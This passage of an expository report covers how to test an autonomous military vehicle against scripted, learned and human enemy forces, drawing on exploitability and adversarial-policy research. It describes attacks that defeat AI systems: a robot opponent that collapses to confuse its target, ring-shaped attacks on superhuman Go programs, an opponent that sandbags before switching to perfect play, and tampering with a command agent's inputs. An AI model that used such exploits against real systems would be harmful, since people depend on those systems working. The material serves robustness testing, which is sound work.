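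Such an enemy would handle the parked vehicle better than the bridge platoon does. It could treat being watched for an hour as a risk, and move. But it chooses from maneuvers that experts have put in its knowledge base, and it recognizes opposing maneuvers by comparing them with known ones. A militia built this way could respond to the vehicle only with maneuvers already in that knowledge base.

### When experts watch and approve

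The usual check on scripted enemy forces is face validation. Experts judge a model's structure as well as its output, according to an Army pamphlet quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Face validation* (2019). In the village test, a few officers with experience of irregular warfare might read the militia's rules, watch some runs and mark anything that looks wrong.

OneSAF's procedure in 2002 had two such checks. Representatives of the Army's branch schools reviewed each form before engineers could use it, and approved it if it portrayed current doctrine accurately. Later, military experts watched the finished behavior on screen and compared it with the form. Both checks catch mistakes, such as a platoon crossing open ground without covering fire, but neither compares the simulated soldiers with real soldiers in battle.

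Experts also disagree, and differences in knowledge are only part of the reason. For his dissertation, *Validating Computational Human Behavior Models*, Goerger ran a series of studies of how experts judge performance in urban combat. He found that their biases had a statistically significant effect on their ratings, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, though it wasn't necessarily large. The choice of officers could therefore help decide whether the militia passes. Most of the argument about realism isn't backed by measurements like this. Goerger also showed ways to reduce the effect of bias.

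Even unbiased experts can rule out absurd enemies without being able to tell the team which of the remaining ones to expect, or how often. A tester could write one script in which the militiamen open fire at 400 meters, another in which they wait until 50, and a third in which they hide their rifles and leave by the back door. An experienced officer could honestly call all three realistic, yet the vehicle might find nearly every man in the first and almost nobody in the third. Experts can also spot impossible behavior, such as a man walking through a wall, much more easily than missing behavior, such as nobody climbing onto a roof in 200 runs.

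The Dupuy Institute (2019) asks how anyone knows that the expert is right, and suggests that if his approval were enough, the military could save money by asking him instead of using the model. This is a little unfair, because an officer can recognize a bad ambush without being able to calculate how 10,000 ambushes would turn out, which the model can do. But any mistakes he made about the enemy will carry over into the model's results.

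Furness and Tyler, in *Fully Automated Simulation Forces (FAFs)*, proposed having trainees judge the automated enemy instead. They worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and wanted to cut the cost of the many people who operate simulated forces in staff exercises. Their standard was that trainees should be unable to tell an automated enemy from one with human operators. They compared this to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and suggested automating part of an exercise to see whether the trainees could identify it.

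Furness and Tyler only proposed this test, but it would be a real experiment that could produce an unfavorable result. The software would be imitating the exercise staff, however. They say its behavior need only represent the person who normally operates the simulation, and the enemy's reasoning would have to suit the commander's training goals. An automated militia could therefore pass by making the same guesses about militias that an American operator would have made.

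A test of prediction would require the officers to write down in advance what the militia will do, such as where it will hide and when it will shoot. The team could then compare these predictions with what people do in a live trial the officers have not seen. This could reveal errors in the predictions, although the people in the trial would still be playing militiamen.

### The case for an enemy that repeats itself

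None of this matters much for some purposes, such as comparing two versions of a vehicle's software. Suppose the old version finds the gunmen in 74 of 100 runs and the new one in 82. If each version were tested on its own random set of situations, the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent margin is about 11 percentage points either way. But suppose both versions are tested on the same 100 situations with the same random draws, and the new one succeeds everywhere the old one did and in eight more. If the two were equally good, each of those eight situations would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of all eight favoring the same one would be 1 in 128. The engineers learn far more from the same number of runs because the scripted enemy behaves the same way for both versions.

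The same property makes *regression testing* possible, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. If the vehicle finds a man at a window on Monday but misses him after a software update on Tuesday, and he did exactly the same thing both days, the engineers know to look for the cause in the update. Developers may change the software every week, and they can't hire thirty soldiers for every round of tests.

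A machine-learned opponent that has stopped learning can repeat itself as well as a scripted one, so repeatability is a reason to use a fixed enemy but not specifically a handwritten one. Handwritten rules add a record of where each rule came from. In the Close Combat Tactical Trainer, the rule about which targets to shoot first cites an Army field manual and a captain at the Army's aviation school, so a reviewer who disagrees with it can consult either source. For a red force, the reviewer can also check each rule against the validated threat. Reinisch and colleagues chose expert knowledge over reinforcement learning partly for this reason. Their system records its decisions and the values behind them for debriefings, whereas they expect learned behavior to need extensive verification because people may struggle to interpret it.

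The test gives a program manager weaker evidence of how the vehicle will do in war. The 82 percent success rate was measured against one script, and even the ranking of the two software versions may not hold against a different enemy. If the new software gained its eight runs by learning to wait at 410 meters, it has improved against this militia but perhaps not at finding people in general. The old software might do better against men who hold their fire. Engineers can guard against this with sensitivity analysis and scripts that the developers never see.

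Someone has to write those extra scripts. Doyle and Portrey point out that an expert also has to modify the model whenever the enemy's tactics or civilians' attitudes and habits change, which is slow and expensive. A real militia can change its tactics quickly, for example by telling thirty men to hold their fire until the target is closer.

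## What theory predicts when the enemy or the population differs from the test

A test team that has written several scripts for the militia must also decide how often to run each one. Suppose the vehicle succeeds 90 percent of the time against militiamen who move by road, 55 percent against those who set out decoys, and 30 percent against those who hide their body heat under insulating blankets. The team expects mostly road movement, so it uses that script in 80 percent of the runs, decoys in 15 percent and blankets in 5 percent. The overall success rate is 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 55 + 0.05 × 30, or about 82 percent. If the militia then discovers that blankets work and uses them every time, the vehicle will succeed only 30 percent of the time, even though its software has not changed.

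A similar gap can open for any fixed system and any list of opponents. Let $V_i$ be the system's score against opponent $i$, and $p_i$ that opponent's share of the runs. The shares add up to 1, so

$$\sum_i p_i V_i \ge \min_i V_i$$

because replacing every score in the sum with the lowest one cannot make the sum larger. The two sides are equal only if every opponent in the mix holds the system to that same lowest score.

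Engineers who work to raise the average may also choose the less useful repair. Raising success against road movement from 90 to 92 percent adds 1.6 points to the overall score, while raising it against blankets from 30 to 50 percent adds only 1 point. But only the second repair would help against a militia that always uses blankets, where it would raise the vehicle's success rate by 20 points. If the engineers raised success against blankets to 60 percent, the militia would do better to switch to decoys, against which the vehicle would succeed 55 percent of the time.

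### Best response and exploitability

Blankets are the militia's best response among these three tactics. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the term for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $\pi$ be the system's fixed policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let $\sigma$ be an opponent's policy. The best response is the $\sigma$ that makes the system's expected score $V(\pi,\sigma)$ as low as possible. *Exploitability* is based on how far that score falls below the *game value* $v^*$, the highest score that any policy could guarantee against every opponent:

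$$\text{shortfall}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} V(\pi,\sigma)$$

Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over both players, but a test of one vehicle requires only that vehicle's shortfall. If the best possible vehicle could guarantee 60 percent success (the game value), the village vehicle would fall 30 percentage points short. Nobody knows the game value for a real village, so testers must use the worst-case score itself.

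Engineers make the enemy's problem easier when they freeze the vehicle's software. Timbers and colleagues point out that once one side's policy is fixed, the contest becomes a problem for a single decision-maker, and the other side can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the best response.

The best response to an autonomous system may look like poor soldiering. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes an opponent built to exploit a program that had learned a game with about four trillion positions. When the opponent was losing, it played weaker moves to lead the program into positions it had not seen. Once the program made a mistake, the opponent switched to perfect play. An excellent infantry officer might miss the vehicle's weaknesses because he would avoid tactics that would be foolish against human soldiers.

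Systems with the same worst case can differ greatly in quality. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts winning. A weakness that an amateur can find in an afternoon is more urgent than one that takes ten thousand simulated battles to find.

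Testers can try only some of the feasible opponents, so the lowest score they find either matches the true worst case or is too optimistic. If one tactic in a thousand defeats the vehicle and testers try a thousand tactics at random, they have about a 37 percent chance of missing every tactic that works. More sophisticated searches have better odds, but they can also miss weaknesses. One method that Timbers and colleagues checked found 99 percent of the possible winnings against one simple poker strategy and only 65 percent against another.

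*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that the most damaging attack settings differ from system to system, so an opponent that defeated an earlier system is not a reliable test of a new one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three opponents by different methods and keeping the most damaging one. This gives a closer estimate of the worst case, but the true worst case may still be worse.

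Finding a weakness is firmer evidence than finding none, at least within the simulator. Testers should still rerun the tactic that exposed it with fresh random draws, because the lowest of many noisy scores is probably low partly by chance.

### Which opponents count as feasible

The worst case depends on which opponents are on the list, and adding opponents can lower it but never raise it. With only road movement and decoys, it is 55 percent. Adding blankets lowers it to 30 percent, and adding militiamen who can see through walls might lower it to zero.

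Testers who rely on intelligence list only tactics that analysts have validated. Testers who rely on search list any tactic the simulator allows, which may include what Petty called Martian behavior. The two groups could therefore agree on every score in the example and still disagree about whether the vehicle's worst case is 55 percent or 30 percent.

Military planners have long had a similar argument about what to prepare for. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, compared American doctrine with John von Neumann's theory of games. The doctrine told commanders to choose the most promising plan given what the enemy could do, and Haywood called it conservative. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, treats enemy intentions as a subset of enemy capabilities, so a plan based on capabilities covers more. He repeats Haywood's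 example of Pearl Harbor, where American strategy had not allowed for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. But he concedes that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover everything an enemy could do. Testers can try many enemy plans without committing forces against each one, but engineers have limited resources to fix the weaknesses they find.

US policy on autonomous weapons now loosely limits the list of countermeasures. The DoD's 2012 policy set no limit on what an adaptive adversary might do, but in 2023 the DoD added the words "realistic and practicable." These words exclude militiamen who see through walls but don't settle the case of the blankets. The 2023 text also requires a new senior review if the countermeasures expected against a modified weapon differ substantially from those expected against the version officials approved. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*,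 calls this provision particularly consequential. The wording may have changed since. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

Evidence about each tactic could settle much of this dispute. If a search in the simulator suggests that blankets defeat the vehicle, analysts can find out whether the militia could buy enough of them. Soldiers can also spend a day moving and shooting under blankets while the real vehicle tries to detect the soldiers. If the militia could buy enough blankets and they work in the trial, it would be hard to justify leaving them off the list merely because no militia has used them yet.

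### Why the worst case may overstate the danger

A real militia doesn't see the vehicle's scores. Its members see the vehicle drive past a house on Tuesday, and they may not know whether to credit the blankets, the curtains or luck. Let $q$ be the chance that they have worked it out, and suppose that otherwise they behave like the test mix. The vehicle's expected success rate is then

$$(1-q) \times 81.75 + q \times 30$$

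which is about 71 percent if $q$ is 0.2 and 56 percent if $q$ is 0.5. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker*, use a related model, in which a government must divide its defenses among several targets when the attacker may or may not be strategic.

Delay has a similar effect. If the militia needs the first half of a year-long deployment to discover the weakness, the vehicle's average success rate for the year is also about 56 percent. That average overstates how reliable the vehicle is for soldiers who depend on it in the second half, when it succeeds 30 percent of the time.

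Tactics also burden the enemy that uses them. Blankets are hot, and men under them move slowly. Suppose the militia considers that burden as bad as 70 points of success for the vehicle, and the work of building decoys as bad as 10. Adding these burdens to the vehicle's success rates gives totals of 90 for road movement, 65 for decoys and 100 for blankets. The militia wants the lowest total, so it chooses decoys, and the vehicle succeeds 55 percent of the time. The militia may also have aims other than defeating the vehicle. After the Gulf War, as Cantwell notes, the allies claimed to have met all their objectives, while the Iraqi government counted its survival as a victory.

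Enemies also fail to make good replies available to them. Cantwell ranked 24 combinations of German and Russian plans for the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, from 1 for the worst German outcome to 24 for the best. The Germans could do no worse than 9 if they withdrew to the Vistula River, the best guarantee of any of their plans, but could do as badly as 1 if they attacked in the south while holding in the north. They attacked in the south and won, and some historians credit the Russians' failure to press their advantage in the north. The ranks are Cantwell's own judgments, and one battle can't show how often such a gamble succeeds.

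Planners can try to estimate how likely each enemy action is. Game theory usually assumes that opponents know each other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua object to this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, because real attackers hide theirs. They would have the defender use intelligence to assign probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs, then work out how likely each attack is. In one example, a government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights. A planner who assumed the worst would always use them, but the paper's figures imply that they are worthwhile only if the chance of a hijacking attempt is above about 31 percent. Someone still has to estimate that chance, and if it is near 31 percent, a small error could reverse the decision.

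Engineers can also tune a system partly to the enemy they expect. In one case in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a partly tuned strategy kept 46 percent of the fully tuned strategy's gain but only 6 percent of its exploitability.

Andam and colleagues recommend a measure between the average and the minimum, called *conditional value at risk*. It is the average score against the hardest opponents, who make up a chosen share of the total. They advise a small share where rare failures are unacceptable. When runs are weighted by the village team's mix, the worst 20 percent are the blanket and decoy runs, which average about 49 percent. This is lower than 82, but it still depends on how often the team chose to run each script.

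### Civilians and a changed mix

A worst-case assumption is much less useful for modeling residents than for modeling the militia. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to an adversary and show that the best way to spend a limited defense budget differs between the two. Residents don't behave at random, but hunger, curfews or shellfire can make some of their behaviors much more common even when none of them is looking for the vehicle's weaknesses.

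Suppose the vehicle sometimes mistakes residents for gunmen, at rates that depend on what they are doing. These numbers are also invented:

| Behavior | Error rate | Share of encounters in the test | Share in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking empty-handed | 0.1% | 95% | 80% |
| Carrying long tools | 1% | 4.9% | 15% |
| Running toward the vehicle | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

If $w_i$ is the share of encounters that involve behavior $i$ and $e_i$ is its error rate, the overall error rate is

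$$E = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

The overall error rate is 0.095 + 0.049 + 0.010, or 0.154 percent, for the test mix and 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.50, or 0.73 percent, for the wartime mix, nearly five times as high. In 10,000 encounters, the vehicle would mistake about 73 residents for gunmen instead of 15. Residents running toward the vehicle account for about 85 percent of the increase, though their share of encounters rose by only 4.9 percentage points.

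The mix of people can also change in ways that help the vehicle, for example if people with tools stay home. Residents who learned what behavior confuses the vehicle would have good reason to avoid that behavior, whereas the militia would do more of it. But residents can't always avoid it, since a family fleeing shellfire can't choose to walk.

Testers can prepare for a different mix of behaviors by measuring the error rate for each behavior separately. They should stage running far more often than it normally occurs in the village, because 10,000 encounters in the test mix would include only about ten runners. When they learn how the population actually behaves, they can put the new share of each behavior into the formula without repeating the test.

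That calculation works only if the error rate for each behavior stays the same. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates three causes of a drop in performance. The first is an increase in harder but familiar cases, and this is the only one that using the new shares corrects for. The second is a change in the relationship between what the software observes and the right answer. If fighters start carrying hoes, a hoe becomes weaker evidence that a man is a farmer. The third is poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. For example, residents might start moving their wounded in handcarts, which nobody included in the test. If such untested behavior made up 2 percent of wartime encounters and the rest kept the wartime mix, the overall error rate could be from 0.7 to 2.7 percent.

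Some residents may also face much more danger than the overall rate suggests. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a statistical procedure that checks whether performance has become unacceptably worse for any sizable subgroup. In the village, that subgroup might be the families who live beside the bridge. If they ran toward the vehicle in half of their encounters with it, the vehicle would mistake them for gunmen more than 5 percent of the time, even if the rate for the whole village were still 0.73 percent.

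## Experiments with learned and search-based opponents

Once engineers freeze the vehicle's software, testers can have a computer search for the militia's best response instead of devising it themselves. They give the simulated militiamen a set of actions, such as walking, crouching, hiding and shooting, and reward them whenever the vehicle fails. A learning program then runs thousands of battles and gradually favors the actions that tend to earn a reward.

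When the militia starts winning, the testers rerun its tactic with new random draws to rule out luck, then sort the failures by cause. The camera may have missed a man lying in a ditch, or detected him but the software classified him as a farmer. The militiamen may also have learned to stand inside a wall, where a bug in the simulator lets them shoot out but stops bullets from coming in. Testers need to fix a bug like that in the simulator, and can't count the losses it causes as evidence about the vehicle.

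### Different ways of searching

This procedure, reinforcement learning against a fixed target, produces a specialized program that may be useless against any other vehicle. In *self-play*, a program learns by fighting copies of itself, so both sides improve together. The two copies can settle into a style of fighting peculiar to themselves, so developers often add a pool of older copies and other opponents. The resulting program may fight well in general but never find a weakness specific to one vehicle.

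*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest way to fail. Testers assign a probability to everything that might happen at each step of a run, such as a gust of wind, a sensor fault or a person stepping out of a doorway. Among all the sequences of events $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that end in failure, the search looks for the one that makes

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t)$$

as large as possible, where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of event $x_t$ given what has already happened. Suppose the vehicle hits a resident if dust covers its lens, which happens in one run in 10, just as somebody steps into the road, which happens in one in 20. It also hits a resident if six unrelated sensors fail together, each with a chance of one in 100. The dusty lens has a probability of 1 in 200 and the six sensors 1 in a trillion, so a successful search reports the lens.

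The method suits dust and sensors, and it suits residents if testers have good data. It suits the militia less well, because a militiaman who learns that stepping into the road stops the vehicle can do it every time, regardless of the probability the testers assigned to that action.

*Adaptive sampling* uses the results so far to choose which conditions to run next. Suppose testers want to know, to within 10 meters, how far away the vehicle can spot a standing man, and they know the answer lies between 0 and 640 meters. Testing at every 10-meter step takes 64 runs. If they start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time, they need only six, provided that the vehicle always spots a man inside the limit and never one beyond it. Real detection is less consistent, so they would have to repeat the runs near the limit. Adaptive sampling efficiently finds where performance falls off,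 but it doesn't produce new tactics, because the testers still decide where the man stands.

### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to play two-player games against programs that controlled simulated robots and were no longer learning. Other researchers had trained these target programs by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long. The attackers could observe what the target did but not its internal calculations, and they received a reward only at the end of each game.

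In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The learned blocker won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary one. The learned blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner a fixed, typical position instead of the real one. This raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent, but against the learned blocker, the blinded runner won 99 percent of the time. The learned blocker's posture had led the runner's software to choose bad moves, while hardly obstructing the runner physically.

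Opponents that merely behaved oddly didn't have the same effect. Blockers that moved at random or stood still won less than 1 percent of these games, but in a simulated penalty shootout such opponents won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time. The village test should therefore include a few militiamen who stand still or move at random, for comparison. If they already defeat the vehicle, testers don't need an elaborate search to show that it has a problem.

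Later researchers have applied the same caution to teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one member of a cooperating team act at random could greatly increase the team's failures. An attacker who takes over one of five cooperating vehicles may therefore succeed only because the team has lost a vehicle. The paper also extends attacks to neutral agents, which belong to neither side. In the village, that would mean searching over the residents' movements as well as the militia's.

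Testers may also be able to search for weaknesses much faster than an enemy could. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against 20 programs that played simulated football. Attackers with access to the target's internal activity did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million. Developers normally have this access and enemies don't, so developers could find a weakness first. Government testers would need the vehicle's manufacturer to give them the same access.

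### What happened when developers repaired the weakness

Gleave and colleagues retrained their targets against the attackers that had beaten them. Retraining protected a target from that particular attacker, but when they repeated the search, they found another that worked. The new attacker did physically interfere with the target, which they took as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually protect against a range of attackers.

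Researchers have since studied several rounds of repairs to programs that play the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The attacker exploited KataGo's handling of *cyclic groups*, stones that form a closed ring. More computing time did not remove the weakness, since the attacker could win even when KataGo ran up to 10 million steps of look-ahead search per move.

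KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the old attacker, after a little more training against the December 2023 version, won 65 percent of games against it with KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version with KataGo running 65,536 steps per move.

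The original attack had won about 97 percent of its games, so the retraining probably helped. But the later attacks closely resembled the first. They used rings with different shapes inside, a change that hardly affects correct play and that people handle easily. Similarly, a vehicle retrained to detect men lying in ditches may still miss men lying on roofs. If testers only repeat the ditch trial after the repair, the vehicle will pass, so they need to run a new search against the repaired software.

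### Learned pilots and commanders

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, used learned opponents on a larger scale in its 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away.

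Lockheed's program trained against itself and 30 other opponents, starting with easy scripted ones. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the program and imitations of rival teams' entries. The software then scheduled more fights against the harder opponents, but capped each opponent's share at 11.7 percent so that the program would not specialize in beating just one.

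The program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons school 5–0, partly with aggressive head-on shots. Five straight wins are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true win rate as low as about 55 percent. The simulator also gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise, so a pilot could not hide or mislead a radar. The trials measured how hard the programs were to beat under those conditions, but gave little evidence of whether they fought like a real enemy.

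Pope and colleagues' comparisons show that a ranking can depend on the opponent. They tested successive versions of the program in 100 fights against each of three opponents. Against one opponent, the fourth version won 42 more fights than it lost, and the third won 23 more. Against another, the third version did better, winning 27 more than it lost, while the fourth won 12 more. Chance may explain part of the reversal, but testing against only one opponent could have led the team to choose the wrong version.

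The team also had trouble repeating results, because the same program gave slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor, by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions per simulated second, these differences occasionally grew until a win became a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. A test team that freezes a learned militia so that it can repeat a trial should check that the militia behaves identically on the computers used for the repeat.

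An attacker can defeat a force by tampering with its data instead of outfighting it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that commanded a blue army in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. In one scenario, the blue force had to cross a dry riverbed and defeat a scripted red force. The researchers slightly altered the information reaching the blue program, choosing the changes with full knowledge of its internal calculations. The program then sent units to places with no enemy troops. Over 100 battles with modest tampering, blue's aviation units finished with an average of about 2 percent of their health and red's with 77 percent.

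The red force followed its usual script throughout, so this experiment measured the damage that corrupted data can do, not how difficult or realistic a learned enemy would be. To corrupt the data in this way, a militia would have to break into the vehicle's network and study a copy of its software, whereas hiding under blankets requires neither. Dabholkar and colleagues also found that partly trained programs were harder to mislead than fully trained ones, but worse at winning battles.

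### Learning enemies in military simulators

Military interest in learned red forces comes largely from frustration with scripted ones. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) reports that simulated pilots are so predictable that instructors have to control many of their actions by hand. A learned red force could be more difficult or more realistic than a scripted one. Testers can measure difficulty as the drop in a system's score when the learned opponent replaces an ordinary one. To measure realism, they have to compare the opponent's behavior with that of real fighters, or at least of people trying to win.

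An early study, *Lessons Learned in Creating an Autonomous Driver for OneSAF* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2014), connected the Army's OneSAF simulation to a program that used game theory to position and direct troops, and measured how long it took to set up a battle. One developer needed 25 minutes to set up a town battle with the program and more than 17 hours without it. A second needed 40 minutes with it and about seven and a half hours without it. A test team could use the time saved to try many more enemies, but setup time doesn't measure how hard the enemies were to beat or how closely they resembled real ones.

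van Oijen and Toubman (2021), in *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, describe learned air-combat opponents at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They taught simulated aircraft to fly in formation with a neural network. For combat, they used *dynamic scripting*, in which the software learns which combinations of handwritten rules work best. They propose giving such a learner to the red side, where it could look for weaknesses in blue tactics. Like Reinisch and colleagues' red fighters, these pilots could use only what people had written for them. NLR's experiments dealt with whether learned behavior could be trained and moved into existing simulators, and van Oijen and Toubman give no scores for difficulty or realism.

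They also found no mention of machine learning on the websites of nine simulation packages, including OneSAF. They warned that some simulators become inaccurate when run faster than real time, which learning usually requires. They hoped that within five to ten years military operators would be using machine learning for simulated forces on their own. Five years later, ITEC's *From scripted to adaptive* (2026), a notice for a conference talk, still presented the integration of self-learning red forces into existing simulators as new.

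In *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, Kelly, Pevey and Roach trained a blue unit to take a town from a red unit that followed a fixed patrol loop, so only the blue side learned. The blue unit learned to hide until the patrol stopped and then open fire. It also learned to shoot from far away, possibly because the simulated enemy's aim was poor at long range. Its developers gave it four stars for movement, four for novel solutions and one for firing, and wrote that it had "essentially no rules." They did not measure realism or difficulty. The experiment showed how readily a learner adapts to the habits of a scripted enemy, much as the village vehicle learned to stop at 410 meters.

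DARPA's more ambitious COMBAT program aimed to produce an AI-controlled red brigade that adapts to blue forces during simulated battles. The brigade was meant to react in ways that human role players could not easily replicate, and to give reasons for its recommendations. DARPA lists the program as complete, but its public summary contains only these aims and no measurements of difficulty or realism.

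The Army's newer project, *A3GENT*, has a similar purpose. It began in 2025 at the Automotive Research Center, which is hosted by the University of Michigan. Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the University of Toledo lead the project. They want an adaptive enemy for testing virtual crew members and digital advisers, software that would help soldiers operate vehicles. The enemy should learn good tactics and also produce unfamiliar ones, so that the software under test can't adjust to a single style.

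One of the project's 2026 papers, on *Stackelberg equilibria*, won a best-paper award at a ground-vehicle symposium in August. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, as the militia can once engineers have stopped changing the vehicle. The researchers also plan to feed live intelligence into the simulation so that it changes scenarios automatically. This could shorten the delay before a new militia tactic reaches the tests. It would also be awkward for the officials who accredit simulations, because the enemy they approved in March might have changed by the April test. The project's public summary lists aims and papers but gives no results on realism or difficulty.

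### A language model plays Russia

A language model can play an enemy without training on the game because it was already trained on much writing about how states and armies behave. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a November 2025 trial by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. In its instructions to the model, the institute specified how much weight to give different Russian institutions and penalized escalation.

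When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way. It also protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed about how to respond. They and four outside experts on Russia found much of the model's behavior recognizable, particularly the preference for pressure that Russia could deny.

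The experts also found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step, and its moves did not seem to reflect a fear of humiliation. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty on escalation and partly to the instructions, which described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it based a safety zone on a maritime convention that does not provide for such zones.

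The evidence that the model adapted is mixed. It changed the kind of pressure it applied as NATO acted, but participants thought it would have kept increasing the pressure whatever they did. Such an enemy may be hard to deal with even if it isn't adaptive.

This trial assessed realism by face validation, which has all the weaknesses of expert judgment that Goerger found. It provides weaker evidence of how difficult the model was as an opponent. The attachés felt pressed, but no human red team played the same game for comparison, and nobody trained the model to find NATO's weak points. Newer models may make fewer factual errors, but they would still need instructions about the leader, and someone would have to decide whether those instructions were right.

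### Moves that no real enemy could make

Learned opponents often win in ways that look absurd, but such a win may still be very useful evidence about a vehicle if a real enemy could use the same tactic. For example, simulated militiamen might beat the vehicle by lying down in the road, which real militiamen can also do, and will if they find that it works. A program manager whose vehicle lost this way would probably object that no real enemy fights like that. The objection is sound if the militiamen won by shooting through a solid wall, because that result is worthless as evidence about the vehicle.

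Testers can prevent impossible moves by limiting what the opponent may do. Gleave and colleagues allowed their attackers to move only their own simulated bodies. In their sumo game, a robot that fell over lost immediately, so the attacker couldn't win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. The rule against falling made the attack weaker and less reliable but did not eliminate it. One target fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker, but the attacker beat two other targets in only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

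Limits on an attacker can also make a search more informative. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found this in games where both players share a score. An attacker that only seeks a low score can refuse to do its part, which brings the score to zero without revealing anything about the other player. When the researchers required attackers to behave rationally, they found a real flaw in a program that plays a cook in a cramped kitchen. The program assumed that the two cooks would always pass each other clockwise. Most residents of the village want the vehicle to get past them safely, so they are more like the second cook than the blocker. A search over their behavior should look for reasonable conduct that the vehicle misunderstands.

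Van Oijen and Toubman observe that the more a modeler makes simulated forces obey human rules, the less room the software has to find creative solutions, so limits that are too tight defeat the purpose of using a learned opponent. Testers could limit a learned militia's speed, equipment, eyesight and numbers, as they could with human players, without requiring it to follow doctrine. They should also report how much training the opponent needed, the measure that Timbers and colleagues suggest, because no real militia can fight 20 million steps' worth of battles against the vehicle, although it might learn a tactic that someone else discovered.

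Experts can help if testers ask them what is feasible. An infantry officer can judge whether a man could crawl 60 meters with a rifle in four minutes, but is less reliable on whether a militia would ever do it. Before 2022, a strong Go player might well have dismissed the ring attack as too simple to trouble a superhuman program, because people handle such positions easily.

The Go researchers had better evidence than an expert's opinion that a person could carry out the attack. One of them, a Go expert, learned to play it without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. But Go is an unusually favorable case for taking an attack out of simulation, because a legal move in the simulation is also legal on a real board. Gleave and colleagues tested only simulated robots, so their experiments don't show whether a real robot would lose to an opponent lying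 on the ground.

Testers can send soldiers out to try the tactic on the real village vehicle, and they may not need many trials. Suppose the simulated vehicle misses men lying flat 90 percent of the time. If the real vehicle had the same weakness, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting a man in all of three independent trials. Three detections would therefore be strong evidence that the simulator had exaggerated the problem, perhaps because it drew men in long grass badly. If the real vehicle misses the man all three times, the program manager can no longer blame the simulator.

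## Live exercises and operational tests against human opponents

Soldiers who are told to win and left to work out how may find weaknesses that no planner or search program has considered, which is less likely if they are only trying out a tactic from a simulation. Testers can give them this freedom in *force-on-force* tests, in which two live forces fight a mock battle, usually with lasers and sensors in place of bullets. The red force may follow a script, play freely, or switch from one to the other during the test. In the best-known American exercise of this kind, which combined live troops with simulation, the red force began with considerable freedom and lost most of it within a week.

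### Millennium Challenge 2002

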